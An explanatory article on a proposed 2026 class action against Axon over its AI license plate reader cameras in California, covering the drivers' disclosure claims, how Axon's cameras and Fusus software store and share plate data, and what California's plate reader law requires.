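# The Class Action Against Axon over AI License Plate Cameras in California

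## What is the lawsuit against Axon about?

On November 3, 2026, a group of drivers filed a proposed class action against Axon Enterprise, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, in federal court in San Francisco. They accuse the company of illegally collecting and storing data on millions of California drivers through cameras that use AI to read license plates. Reuters reported the suit the next day. The law firm Gibbs Mura says it filed the complaint with co-counsel. The suit is only a month old, so most of what follows is allegation.

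An automated license plate reader (ALPR, or "plate reader") is a camera with software that turns a photograph of a passing plate into text. The text goes into a database with the place, date and time, and police can search it later. Gibbs Mura, in *Motorola License Plate Reader (ALPR) Privacy Lawsuit*, contrasts this with a traffic camera, which often takes a picture only when somebody runs a light or speeds. A plate reader records every car that goes by, and the record can stay in the database for years. Gibbs Mura is a law firm that brings lawsuits over such practices, but its account of the basic mechanism is close to Axon's. In written testimony sent to Kentucky legislators on September 1, Axon's chief legal officer, Isaiah Fields, describes a camera that photographs each passing vehicle and extracts the plate number and the state that issued it (Axon, 2026). The system then compares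 the plate with a hotlist, a list of wanted plates, and alerts a human user if there is a match. The lawsuit is mostly about the stored records of cars that don't match any plate on the hotlist.

Axon, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, started in 1993 as a stun gun company and was called Taser International until 2017. It began selling body cameras in 2009, and it also sells police departments storage for the large amount of video they produce, under the name Axon Evidence. Its real-time crime center software, Fusus, combines existing cameras, body cameras, drones and other equipment into one picture for the police, according to Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026), the summary of a talk on Axon's products. Axon also sells license plate readers, and the market has lately moved in its favor. Several Arizona police agencies canceled their contracts with its rival Flock Safety in August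 2026 over misuse of data, FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse* (2026), and Axon said it was building AI tools to prevent misuse of its own readers. 404 Media, in *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*, found a handful of cities across the country that had dropped Flock and switched immediately to Axon.

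In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of a large group with the same grievance. This one is "proposed" because a judge has to certify the class before the named plaintiffs can represent anybody else. Until then, the other drivers are not parties to the case. They don't need to do anything, and a ruling for or against Axon doesn't bind them.

### What the drivers allege

The lawsuit is mainly about disclosure. The plaintiffs accuse Axon of breaking California privacy law by not disclosing how it collects, uses and passes on drivers' information, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Miljontals bilister registrerade av AI-kameror*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid that draws on the Reuters report. IBTimes UK's *Axon Sued for Allegedly Collecting Data on Millions of California Drivers* (2026) reports more specifically that Axon allegedly failed to publish a privacy policy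 required by California law. This is evidently the state's 2015 plate reader law (Civil Code sections 1798.90.5 to 1798.90.55), which requires anyone who operates a plate reader system to publish a usage and privacy policy.

California permits license plate readers under certain conditions. As far as the published accounts show, the drivers seem to argue that a company that runs such a system without meeting those conditions is collecting and storing the data unlawfully. This claim is narrower than the phrase "illegally collecting data on millions of drivers" suggests, because the drivers don't have to persuade a judge that photographing plates on a public road is unlawful in itself. Under their theory, each record was collected unlawfully, whether or not anyone looked at it.

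Gibbs Mura's summary includes allegations of unlawful sharing as well as unlawful collection and storage, but it doesn't say with whom Axon allegedly shared data. According to IBTimes UK, the plaintiffs also claim that Axon combines plate data with information from other sources through Fusus and Axon Evidence. They describe the system as an extensive surveillance infrastructure that the public can hardly avoid. Stenlund reports that the plaintiffs put the number of Axon cameras in California at more than 1,000, some beside busy roads and others in police cars.

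A rough check against Flock's numbers suggests that a thousand or so cameras, a count that comes only from the plaintiffs, could plausibly have tracked millions of drivers. In a letter to Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, the US senator Josh Hawley (2026) cites Flock's claim of more than 120,000 cameras and more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. That is about 170,000 scans per camera per month, and at the same rate 1,000 cameras would make about 170 million. Many of those would be repeat scans of the same commuters. A camera in a patrol car also records different traffic from one on a pole, and Axon may have had far fewer cameras in 2023 than it has now. Even if these factors greatly reduce the number of drivers, it could still be in the millions, and it is probably not the number Axon will fight hardest over.

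The proposed class consists of drivers whose plates the cameras recorded and whose data Axon's systems have processed or stored since 2023. The starting year is probably based on the time limit for claims. In *Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras Lawsuit*, Gibbs Mura tells drivers that they have three years from a violation to bring a claim. Drivers would not need to show that an officer misused their data to be included in the class. The plaintiffs want more than $5 million in damages and a court order to stop what they say is illegal handling of the data.

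Neither Gibbs Mura's summary nor Stenlund's article names the plaintiffs or the judge, and neither gives a case number or a full list of the legal claims. *Class Action Hits Axon Over License Plate Surveillance Tech* (2026), an early article from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against plate readers, relayed a National Law Review report that Gibbs Mura had sued. The site said it didn't yet know the legal theories or the size of the class.

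The reports on Axon clearly support only one claim, the one about disclosure. The lawsuit may also include counts similar to those in an earlier case against Flock, because plaintiffs' lawyers tend to reuse a structure that works, but this is a guess. *Javorsky vs Flock Complaint* (2026), filed in February, has five counts, the last of them under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful and unfair business practices.

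### How it compares with the suits against Flock and Motorola

Gibbs Mura has now sued three plate reader companies. It filed an amended complaint against Flock on April 3, 2026, and one against Motorola Solutions and its subsidiary Vigilant on July 16. A federal judge has since merged the Flock suit with two similar ones as *In re Flock Safety ALPR Litigation* (No. 3:26-cv-02375) in the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco. Court-appointed lawyers now lead that case.

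The main accusation against Flock is that it let federal agencies and out-of-state police see Californians' data, which Gibbs Mura says state law bars California agencies from sharing with them. The firm makes much the same accusation against Motorola, alleging that it knowingly enabled and profited from such sharing, and adds that Motorola's privacy policy was inadequate. In press accounts of the Axon suit, the missing privacy policy comes first, and sharing appears only as a single word in the firm's summary.

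To prove unlawful sharing, plaintiffs need logs showing that particular data reached someone who had no right to it, and the company or the police usually hold those logs. The disclosure claim is easier to check because anyone can look on a company's website for a posted policy. Its weak point is harm, since it's not obvious how a driver is harmed when a company doesn't post its policy.

A February 2026 ruling made that weakness less of an obstacle. In *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, a California appeals court held that a driver could proceed with a claim against a parking garage that had not publicly displayed its plate reader policy. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026), credits the ruling with a new wave of proposed class actions, campaigns to recruit plaintiffs, and investigations into operators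 and vendors, including malls, hotels and medical centers. In May the state's highest court declined to review the decision. This is probably why the drivers lead with the policy in a suit filed six months later, though none of the lawyers in the case has said so publicly.

### Axon's position

Axon had not commented on the allegations when Stenlund's article appeared on November 5, and no response in the press or in court has come to light since. The silence doesn't mean much yet, because federal rules normally give a defendant 21 days to respond after formal delivery of the complaint, or 60 days from the date it was asked to waive formal delivery if it agrees to do so. The two sides also often agree on a later date.

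What exists is Fields's testimony to the Kentucky legislators, from two months before the suit. It is the best available guide to the defense. The core of it is that the police agency that deploys the cameras owns and controls the data, while Axon is merely a "processor and custodian" on the agency's behalf. Each agency decides how long to keep its records and whom to share them with. Sharing between agencies is off by default, and it starts only when one agency invites another and the other accepts. Federal accounts can't take part in it. Axon runs no national pool of plate data, Fields writes, and has no standing access to what agencies store. Nor does it sell the data or use it for purposes of its own without an agency's separate written consent. (There is an optional program through which agencies can help improve the product, but full plate reads stay out of that as well.)

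If a court accepts this view, it would naturally conclude that the police departments have to publish a policy and that the drivers have sued the wrong party. The testimony also fits that reading. Axon offers agencies an optional web portal where they can publish their retention periods, usage figures and sharing partners, and Fields encourages them to use it. So Axon treats disclosure as something agencies do if they choose. Fields doesn't mention a usage and privacy policy of Axon's own, though there was no particular reason to bring up a California requirement in a letter about Kentucky.

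The testimony deserves moderate weight. Axon's chief legal officer wrote it for lawmakers who were deciding how to regulate the company's product. It describes how the system is built, but a California department may have changed the default settings considerably. Still, the testimony is specific, and much of it can be checked. Fields says the system records every access, settings change and sharing decision in a log that nobody can alter. If that's true, the logs could support or contradict Axon's account once the plaintiffs' lawyers see them.

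The drivers say Axon aggregates plate data with other information, while Fields says each agency's data sits in its own isolated environment, unmixed with that of other agencies. These claims can both be true. Axon sells its Fusus software to join data sources, and Fusus could put a city's plate reads next to that city's body camera video and drone footage without merging them with another city's records. The two claims would conflict if the drivers allege that Axon merges data across agencies, but the published accounts don't make clear whether they do.

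The disagreement over tracking is similar. Fields writes that the readers are not facial recognition, do not identify drivers, and are not used to build a profile of anyone's movements. But a database of plates with times and places can show where a car has been, even if it was not designed to. DeFlock The USA makes the common argument that weeks of such records can reveal where a person lives, works or worships. How much Axon's records could reveal about a driver depends on how densely its cameras cover the places that driver goes.

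The two sides largely agree that Axon makes and supports plate readers for police across the country, and that these record the plate, an image of the vehicle, the time and the place. They also largely agree that the records go to cloud storage, of which Axon calls itself the custodian. The number of cameras in California, the number of drivers affected and the claim that any sharing was unlawful all come from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs also allege that the policy is missing, but the main dispute there will probably be over whether Axon had to publish one at all.

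### The Senate inquiry and the next steps in court

Hawley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, sought answers from Axon before the drivers did. On September 2, a day after the Kentucky testimony, he wrote to Smith that he was investigating how the company collects, keeps and shares camera data. His letter contained ten questions and twelve document requests, with a deadline of September 16. He asked, for instance, whether customers can search statewide or nationwide by default, how many of them keep data beyond the default period, and how many confirmed cases of misuse Axon knows of for each year since 2021. The answers would also be useful to the plaintiffs.

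Hawley's letter is weak evidence against Axon, however, because every case of abuse or error he cites involves Flock. He reasons that Axon is building the same kind of network and so raises the same concerns. That is a fair reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that anything similar has happened with Axon's cameras.

Axon's likely next step is a motion to dismiss. In deciding it, the judge would assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and consider only whether they amount to a violation of the law. If Axon wins, the case could end without anyone having examined its databases. If it loses, the plaintiffs can demand documents and testimony, but they would still have to prove their claims. Rulings in the Flock litigation, which began months earlier in the same district, may well come first. They wouldn't bind the judge in Axon's case, but both sides would cite whatever parts helped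 them.

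## How do Axon's cameras turn passing cars into searchable records?

The drivers say Axon collects their data, while Axon says the police do. Both are describing the same equipment, so much of the dispute depends on who does what from when a car passes a camera until its record is deleted.

### The cameras

Axon sells three products that read license plates. Outpost is a fixed camera that usually runs on solar power, and Lightpost is one that draws power from a streetlight. Fleet 3 is a camera system for patrol cars.

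The Outpost user guide (Axon, 2025) describes a weatherproof camera with its own processor, battery and mobile data connection. It can also run on mains power, and with the standard solar panel it lasts up to three days without sun. After setup, it works unattended. According to Axon's product page, it can be mounted on poles, buildings, vehicles, trailers and trees, and it can cover several lanes at highway speed, day and night. A ring of lights on the camera stays dark in normal operation unless the agency turns on a setting called Community Visibility. With the setting off, the camera gives passing drivers no sign that it has read their plates.

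Axon built Lightpost with Ubicquia. It can be mounted on an existing streetlight within minutes and needs no new pole or trench, according to *Axon Lightpost*, a product notice on the police trade site Officer.com. In the talk that Stanford Law School published, Lightpost's product manager, Charley Moore, said Axon launched it in December 2025. The Officer.com notice also presents Outpost as new, and describes both fixed cameras as joining Fleet 3. The proposed class goes back to 2023, so any Axon plate records from the first year or two of that period probably came mostly from patrol cars, whose coverage depends on where officers drive.

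Moore said some cities have run pilots with as few as four cameras, enough to watch the roads in and out of town, while others have 50 or many more. In August the City of Hayward (2026), in the San Francisco Bay Area, put before its council a five-year agreement with Axon costing up to $2,945,000, which included 64 replacement plate readers and a drone program. The council approved the switch from Flock to Axon, according to the government contracts site Govly. At least 230 police and sheriff's departments in California use plate readers, from Axon or other companies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

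### What happens when a car passes

The recommended height for an Outpost camera is 10 to 12 feet above the ground. The camera uses infrared light, which drivers can't see, to read plates in the dark. In its installation guide, Axon warns installers to keep reflective signs out of the main view because they bounce this light back at the camera and can spoil the picture.

Software inside the camera finds the plate in the video, reads the characters and works out which state issued it. Outpost uses Axon's own software, Moore said, while Lightpost currently uses another company's. Axon doesn't explain either in much detail, but these are standard tasks for machine learning, in which software learns from many labeled pictures what a plate or a letter looks like.

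Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case*, a document about how the company studies reading errors, describes more fully what a read contains. Along with the plate and the state, a read includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 and values for how blurred and how bright the image was. In the document's example, the software misread a plate beginning with 3SAM as 35AM. Standard California plates have long had one digit, then three letters, then three digits, so software that knows the format could catch the misplaced 5. The format wouldn't help it catch one letter mistaken for another.

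Axon advertises that Outpost can also identify a vehicle's make, model and color, which is again a task for machine learning. Fields doesn't mention these features in Axon's testimony to the Kentucky legislators. He lists the contents of a read as the plate, the state, an image, the time and the place. He may be describing only the plate record, with the vehicle's features stored or computed separately, but the testimony alone gives an incomplete idea of what police can search for.

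The camera immediately sends its results to Fusus over the mobile network and deletes its temporary images after a successful upload. If the connection drops briefly, the camera keeps reading plates while it tries to reconnect. The image of the car also goes to the cloud, where Axon's systems process and store it.

The system then checks the plate against hotlists. These can include the agency's own list of plates from open investigations and the list in the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database for police. This step needs no AI because the computer only looks up a string of characters in a list. The person who reviews an alert has to catch any misread plate or outdated hotlist entry before officers stop the wrong car. The record goes into the database whether or not there is a match.

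### How police search the records

Moore described a hit-and-run from Lightpost's trial period that shows how the parts work together. The victims gave officers a picture of the car that had hit them, with the plate visible. The officers put the plate on a hotlist so that they would get an alert if another Lightpost camera saw it. They also searched the old records for every place where the cameras had already caught the car, and that gave them the nearest location. A traffic camera close by, also connected to Fusus, showed it turning into a parking lot. Officers made an arrest there 20 minutes after the first call and found $80,000 worth of drugs. (This is a single success that Axon picked for a product talk.)

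The officers could search old records only because the system had stored reads of the car before anyone was looking for it. With only a hotlist, they could have learned where the car went next, but not where it had been. This is the practical case for keeping data on everyone, which the drivers object to.

Older plate readers could do all of this too, as long as the police had a plate number. AI mainly adds the ability to search without one. Moore said officers could have looked for something like a "blue vehicle" instead. *More than just plate reads*, an Axon article promoting the cameras, describes a hypothetical child abduction in which police know only that the suspect drove off in a silver SUV. In this example, Outpost finds a match with a roof rack and a bumper sticker. A search like this can help when a witness didn't catch the plate. It also returns more people who have nothing to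 do with the crime, since a full plate number belongs to one car, while a city may have hundreds of silver SUVs.

An officer has to enter a reason and choose a category of offense before a search returns results, according to Fields. The agency decides which categories to permit, and a search outside them returns nothing. This should stop some careless searches, but it does less against an officer willing to lie, because the software can check that the category is on the list but not, as far as Fields describes it, that the case exists. Hawley has asked Axon whether the system checks the stated reason against any outside record, and whether a search goes ahead if an officer types only "investigation."

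### Fusus and Axon Evidence

The plaintiffs' claim that Axon combines plate data with other information is largely about two products, Fusus and Axon Evidence. Police use Fusus to watch and search what is happening now, and Axon Evidence to store case material such as body camera video.

Fusus works with cameras that Axon didn't make. A small box called a Fusus core connects to a building's network, takes in video from the cameras there and passes it on. It can also run AI on video from cameras that have no AI of their own. Police departments get some of these boxes with their subscription and can give them free to gas stations, shops and other businesses. Each business signs an agreement with the police about when officers may view its cameras. According to a Fusus product card from Axon (2024), the system can also bring other sources together on one map, including gunfire detectors, door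 access systems, the police dispatch feed and officers' live locations.

The plaintiffs count more than 1,000 Axon cameras, but that figure may leave out other companies' cameras whose data Axon's software handles. Redlands, in Southern California, runs 55 plate readers and planned to test 10 demonstration cameras with Axon's platform, according to Community Forward Redlands' *Redlands City Council approves $3.5 million Axon contract for police body cameras*. Axon's *Unlock more insights across every camera* also promotes a network of compatible cameras from other companies. An Axon system could therefore hold records of drivers who never passed an Axon camera, though it isn't clear whether the class would include them.

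Moore said that Fusus doesn't do facial recognition, and the City of Orlando's *Privacy FAQs* say the same of that city's system. But Fusus's AI can search video for people by their clothing, and Moore mentioned shirt color, shoes and pants. Outpost has a second sensor for live video, which an authorized Fusus user can switch on remotely while the first keeps reading plates. Fleet 3 can stream video too, and agencies can allow this even when the car's cameras are only buffering, meaning they hold recent video temporarily without saving it as a recording. According to Axon's guide to the live map, a log shows who watched a stream and when.

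Writing for the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group, McCray Jones (2026) argues in *The Axon Police State* that the danger lies in connecting the cameras: a plate reader records someone's car near a protest, and then drones, body cameras and shop cameras record the person on foot. This is a fair description of what Fusus could make possible, and it is close to how Axon sells the product. Jones also claims, without giving a source, that Axon can use AI to predict people's movements. The closest statement in Axon's own material is a line in the 2024 product card about "predictive live camera tracking," which sounds more like guessing which camera a moving target will reach next than forecasting where someone will be on a given day.

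In Moore's hit-and-run case, the officers themselves got a location from the plate records and then chose a traffic camera near it. Nothing in Axon's descriptions shows the software automatically keeping a file on each driver, though an officer can enter a car's plate to get its recorded locations.

When an incident becomes a case, police can move the video and other data about it from Fusus to Axon Evidence. Axon says the transfer preserves the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. The two products' roles overlap. Agencies also use Axon Evidence to manage their Outpost cameras, for example, and the document on reading errors refers to an agency's original plate data as being in Axon Evidence.

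### Sharing and audit logs

If two agencies agree to share, the partner's officers search the first agency's database without receiving a copy of it, and the first agency can cut them off at any time. Fields writes that a new connection starts at the narrowest setting, which shows the partner only reads that match its own hotlist. The agency that owns the data can widen this access and limit which kinds of offenses its partners may search for. Partners can't pass their access on to a third agency.

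These limits apply to the database, not to what officers learn from it. An officer who finds a car's location in another city's records can still tell someone by phone. Agencies can also share information without connecting their systems. The Hennepin County Sheriff's Office in Minnesota handles requests from other agencies one at a time, and its commanders review them. The audit trail in Axon's system shows the agency, the person who asked and the case number, according to an audit by the Minnesota Security Consortium.

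The defaults may also matter less than Axon implies. Jalopnik's *Some Municipalities Are Replacing Flock Cameras With Axon* reports that Flock also leaves sharing to its customers, and 75% of them opt in to its national lookup service. Axon says it has no national pool to opt in to, so its customers would have to build their networks one invitation at a time. That is slower and leaves a clearer record of who agreed to what, but a large network could still form.

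The audit log is the main check on this system. In *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?*, Cox (2026) describes four reports that agencies can export from the log. The first lists the agency's own searches, with the time, the officer's name and badge number, the plate and the stated reason. The second covers activity across the agencies that share data, the third gives the history of which agencies were invited or removed, and the fourth lists changes to hotlists. Fields writes that the log also covers deletions.

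Fields writes in the testimony that the system requires a reason for every search, but also that the log includes the stated reason "when configured." Agencies may be able to turn off the reason field, or they may only be able to leave it out of the log. A log without reasons would still show who searched for which plate, but it would make it much harder to tell a proper search from an improper one.

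The log also helps only if somebody reads it. Agencies can review it whenever they like, and they can black out plate numbers, case numbers and officers' names before releasing a report. By late September, Cox's outlet, 404 Media, had obtained activity reports from six agencies in Washington, Maine, Georgia, Texas and Minnesota, but none from California.

### How long the records last, and how many there are

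An agency can keep reads that never matched a hotlist for a shorter period than reads that belong to an open case, and the system automatically deletes ordinary reads when their retention period ends. Axon's staff may still be involved in choosing or entering the settings. Moore said that Axon works out the local rules on keeping video before it installs Fusus, and the setup services in Axon's standard contract include configuring a customer's retention settings.

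That contract, Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), allows retention periods from 30 days to 99 years, though a customer may set only 10% of its content to the full 99. The clause covers customer content in general and seems to be written for evidence files, so the 30-day minimum may not apply to plate reads. If it does, a police department that wanted to delete unmatched reads after a week would have to negotiate an exception.

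Once the system has run for one full retention period, the number of records in the database is roughly the number of reads per camera per day, times the number of cameras, times the retention period in days. The total then stops growing, because each day's new reads replace the ones that expire.

Hayward, for example, has 64 cameras. The number of reads per Axon camera isn't public, but the Flock average from Hawley's letter, about 5,600 a day, can serve as a stand-in.

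We also assume that the city keeps every read for 30 days, the general limit proposed in a California bill that LAist reported on. Hayward's actual setting may differ.

5,600 reads × 64 cameras × 30 days ≈ 10.8 million records

With a one-year retention period, the total would be about 131 million. The Flock average is the weakest part of this estimate, since a camera on a freeway ramp may read many times more plates than one on a side street. If Hayward's cameras read half as many plates as that average, the totals would be half as large.

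A driver who passes two of the cameras on the way to work and again on the way home would have about 84 records after 30 days, 21 of them workdays. After a year, the driver would have roughly 1,000, enough to show a change of job or a new regular stop. Nearly all the records in the database would belong to cars that matched no hotlist, so keeping those records for less time would shrink the database almost in proportion.

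Deleting a read may not delete everything that came from it. Hawley has asked Axon what happens to "vehicle fingerprints" and embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that summarize a car's appearance so software can find similar cars. If Axon's system stores the fingerprints and embeddings separately, they could outlast the photograph. Fields's testimony doesn't cover this.

### Who controls the data

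The division of work between Axon and the police looks like this in Axon's own documents:

| Step | Police agency | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Buys it and gets the permits | Supplies it, and may help with permits and installation |
| Reading plates | Uses the results | Supplies the software and updates it remotely |
| Hotlists | Chooses the lists and reviews alerts | Runs the comparison |
| Storage | Owns the records | Hosts them, sometimes through subcontractors |
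| Retention | Sets the period | Runs the automatic deletion |
| Sharing | Invites and accepts partners | Runs the system that applies the settings |
| Audit log | Reviews it and releases reports | Runs the system that keeps it |

Axon runs most of the system, but the agency makes most of the decisions. Whether that makes Axon an "operator" under California law is a separate question. The contract terms behind the table divide these roles less clearly than the testimony does.

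Under Axon's 2026 agreement, the customer keeps all rights to its content, but Axon may use it to provide, maintain and secure its services, fix problems and enforce the agreement. Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement for Agency* (2022), an older contract in the files of Santa Ana, in Southern California, has the same basic rule, and its section on the agency's ownership stays in force after the contract ends. It defines the agency's content to include whatever the agency uploads to Axon's cloud or creates in it. These are general terms, and they don't show that Santa Ana uses Axon's plate readers.

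Under the 2026 terms, Axon keeps a departing customer's content for 90 days so the customer can retrieve it, then deletes it unless the law forbids that. The customer can ask for written proof of deletion.

The documents differ on who decides where an agency's data is stored. Fields writes that the agency selects the government cloud region. Under the standard contract, Axon chooses the data center locations, although it must keep American customers' data in the United States. Both could be true if Axon offers a choice of regions and then picks the data centers within them.

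Fields also writes that Axon encrypts the data with AES-256, a standard method, both on its way to the cloud and in storage. Neither he nor the contract makes clear who holds the keys. A company that holds the keys can technically read the data, whatever its rules. Axon's systems need readable data to compare plates with hotlists and run searches, so they can probably use the keys in some form, with permissions and logs to keep employees out. Fields writes that employees get access only temporarily, when an agency asks for support.

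The contract's terms for Fusus are looser. They allow Axon to collect, use, transfer and disclose customer content in the context of several activities, including "undertaking data analytics." The contract doesn't define that phrase, and the product terms take priority over the rest of the agreement. Axon may well mean something modest, such as measuring how customers use the software, and there's no public evidence that it has done more. Still, the clause is hard to reconcile with Fields's assurance that Axon doesn't use plate data for unrelated analysis without separate written consent.

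Axon also claims more control over records of how customers use its services, including their search logs. When these records contain personal data, Axon counts as an independent "data controller," meaning it decides what to do with the data, and it may use the records to develop and improve its products. The logs would presumably include any plate an officer searched for.

Axon promises in the contract not to train its AI models on customer content unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing. But under the same contract, Axon enrolls customers by default in the basic level of its Customer Experience Improvement Program, which lets it use their content to develop its products after software has removed identifying information. Customers can opt out by email. Fields told the Kentucky legislators that an agency "may join" the program, which suggests that enrollment isn't automatic. These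 terms date from July 2026, so California agencies that signed earlier may have different ones.

Under the program, Axon takes fairly limited data from plate reads. Software goes through reads and users' corrections, and exports only the left or right half of each plate, with the state but no more precise location. It skips plates of three characters or fewer and deletes its temporary copies within 30 minutes. Axon uses the results to find and fix reading errors, and keeps the half-plates for up to a year, which can be much longer than the agency keeps the original.

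Axon writes that nobody can reconstruct a plate from half of it. That is true of a half-plate alone, but the export also includes the plate's format. If the visible half is 3SAM and the rest is three digits, only 1,000 plates are possible. Without a time or a street, a list of those plates would be little use for tracking anyone, so the privacy risk seems small.

Under the same program, Axon trains the object detection models for its video redaction tool on customers' videos and the boxes that users draw over things they want to hide (Axon, 2026). The published use for plate reads doesn't include such training, but Axon could add it by publishing a new use and notifying participants. Fifteen days later, it may start the training for every agency at the basic level that hasn't opted out.

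## What does California's plate reader law require?

The drivers say Axon had to publish a policy and didn't. California's law is fairly specific about what such a policy must contain, but much less specific about how anyone may use the cameras.

### Why California passed the law

State Senator Jerry Hill introduced the bill, SB 34, in December 2014. California already let its Highway Patrol keep plate data for up to 60 days, or longer for evidence and felony investigations, and barred it from selling the data. The official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 34* (2015), a July 2015 draft, starts from the 60-day rule, which didn't cover city police, county sheriffs or private companies.

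Legislative staff described SB 34's aim as "a minimal set of privacy standards," according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, a January 2026 brief. As McGuireWoods points out, the statute doesn't define which purposes are allowed or prescribe how an operator should protect or share the data. It also sets no maximum retention period, so a police department could keep every plate read for five years if its policy stated that period and it followed the law's other rules.

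The policy must ensure that the handling of plate data is "consistent with respect for individuals' privacy and civil liberties." The statute doesn't explain that phrase, and a court could interpret it broadly.

### Security and the policy

Section 1798.90.51 requires an operator, roughly whoever runs the system, to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" to protect plate data from unauthorized access, destruction, use, modification or disclosure. The safeguards must be operational, administrative, technical and physical, so encryption alone wouldn't be enough. An operator would also need, for instance, rules on which employees can open the database.

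Published accounts of the Axon suit don't mention a break-in or leak. But plaintiffs could describe unlawful sharing as a failure to prevent unauthorized disclosure, which may be why Gibbs Mura quotes the security duty on its page about the Flock case. SB 34 also brought plate data under the state's data breach law, which requires a company to disclose a breach if the data links plates to drivers' names and either part was unencrypted.

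The operator must also have a usage and privacy policy, make it available to the public in writing, and post it "conspicuously" on its website if it has one, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.51*. In *Automated License Plate Reader Technology Raises Concerns Over Private Sector Compliance* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth advises businesses to post the policy at the location of the cameras as well. The statute doesn't specifically require this, and it would be hard to do for a camera in a moving patrol car.

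The policy must contain at least seven items, the last five of which appear in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*:

- the authorized purposes for using the system and collecting plate data
- the job titles or other designations of the employees and contractors who may use the system or collect the data, and the training they need
- how the operator will monitor the system for security and compliance with privacy laws
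- the purposes of any sale, sharing or transfer of the data, with the process and restrictions that apply
- the title of the official custodian or owner responsible for carrying out these duties
- the reasonable measures the operator will take to keep the data accurate and correct errors
- the retention period, and how the operator will decide whether and when to destroy the data

These requirements seem unchanged since 2015. The 2026 copy in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.90.51* lists only the original act as its source. So Axon can't easily argue that the rules were new when the proposed class period began in 2023.

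### The access log

An operator that looks at plate data, or lets someone else look at it, must keep a record of that access. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.52* requires the record to include the date and time, the plate number or other details used in the search, the username and organization of the person searching, and the purpose. The operator must therefore log a search for a silver SUV with a roof rack even if nobody typed in a plate.

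Axon's audit log closely matches these requirements, except that agencies may be able to leave out the stated reason. An operator in California that left it out would be breaking the law.

Under the same section, an operator must require people to use plate data only for the purposes its policy authorizes. An operator without a policy has no authorized purposes to enforce, so the drivers could argue that a missing policy violates section 52 as well as section 51. They might also argue that every police search was unauthorized, but that argument seems much weaker, especially where the police department had published its own policy.

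### End-users and public agencies

End-users, the people and organizations that access or use a system, have nearly the same duties. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.53* repeats the requirements for security and a publicly posted policy. Its main addition is that an end-user's policy has to include a process for periodic audits of the system. If a company operates the system and the police use it, each has to publish its own policy.

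Section 1798.90.55 applies only to public agencies. Before an agency starts using plate readers, it must give the public a chance to comment at a regular meeting of its governing body. It may sell, share or transfer plate data only to another public agency, and only as other law permits. The law defines a public agency as "the state," any city or county, or any of their agencies, including the police. The Attorney General reads this definition as covering only California bodies.

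The section doesn't count data hosting as selling, sharing or transferring, so a California police department can store its reads in Axon's cloud without breaking this rule. This exception may not cover everything in Axon's Customer Experience Improvement Program. Fixing reading errors is arguably part of running a hosted service, but Axon also gets to improve its product.

The ban on sharing in section 55 applies to the agency, not its supplier, so if the improvement program did go beyond hosting, the police department would be the violator. To hold Axon responsible for unlawful sharing, the drivers will probably have to rely on another provision, such as the duty to protect data from unauthorized disclosure.

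### What Axon has published

A web search found no Axon usage and privacy policy under the California law. This is weak evidence that none exists, because it was a single search and didn't include going through Axon's own website, where the law would require an operator to post one. The allegation is somewhat better evidence, because federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a complaint, and checking a company's website for a policy is easy. The search also found no sign that Axon had posted or changed a policy since the suit, but it could have missed that too.

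Axon has published statements on several of the required subjects. The most useful are Fields's testimony of September 1, 2026, the standard contract with July 2026 terms, and the undated document on plate-reading errors. The table compares them with what an operator's policy must contain.

| Required item | Closest statement from Axon | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The contract lists Axon's own uses, such as running and securing its services. Fields says agencies choose the permitted search categories. | A list of purposes for the plate reader system |
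| People and training | Fields says employees get temporary access when an agency asks for support. | Job titles and training requirements |
| Monitoring | Fields describes encryption and a log of every access. | How Axon checks compliance with privacy laws |
| Sale and sharing | Fields says Axon doesn't sell the data, and agencies share it by invitation. | The California limits on sharing |
| Responsible official | Axon calls itself the custodian and the agency the owner. | The title of the person or office responsible |
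| Accuracy | The document on reading errors describes weekly or monthly reports on misreads. | A general process for correcting stored records |
| Retention | The contract allows 30 days to 99 years for customer content. Fields says agencies set the period. | A stated period for plate reads and how Axon would decide on deletion |

Axon has said something useful about five of the seven items. The gaps are clearest for training and the responsible official. But a driver who wanted to know Axon's rules would have to piece them together from a letter to Kentucky legislators, a sales contract and a technical document. Those don't seem to amount to a policy posted conspicuously on a website. If the judge decides that Axon is an operator, these documents would probably be a poor defense, and Axon would need to produce an actual policy.

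Axon also promised better "data security, transparency and privacy" in its launch release for Fleet 3, but that promise is too general to include any of the seven items. A general privacy notice for visitors to Axon's website wouldn't be enough either, unless it also gave these details about the plate readers.

If the police departments are the only operators, only their policies matter for compliance. Axon's optional portal for agencies covers parts of the sharing and retention requirements, but a department that relied on it alone would still lack most of what the law requires.

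Other plate reader companies have published policies. DRN, which sells access to plate data, has posted a *California ALPR Privacy Policy* that describes the system as "operated by the company" and applies to its employees, customers and the affiliates who run its cameras. Vigilant Solutions, a Motorola subsidiary that supplies police, says in its *LPR Usage and Privacy Policy* (2023) that it keeps usage logs and audits them periodically. It also says it is "not aware of any individual privacy interest" in the data, which it calls anonymous.

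These policies show that a plate reader company can write one without much trouble, but not that the law required Axon to. Both policies cover people who collect plate data for the companies, whereas Axon says the police collect the data.

A company that publishes a policy can still be sued. DRN's system held more than nine billion plate images, and its policy, adopted in 2015, contained all seven items, according to Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the States ALPR Law* (2026). A driver sued anyway, claiming that DRN had adopted the policy only for appearances. That kind of claim is harder to prove than a missing policy because the plaintiff has to show that the company didn't follow its own rules.

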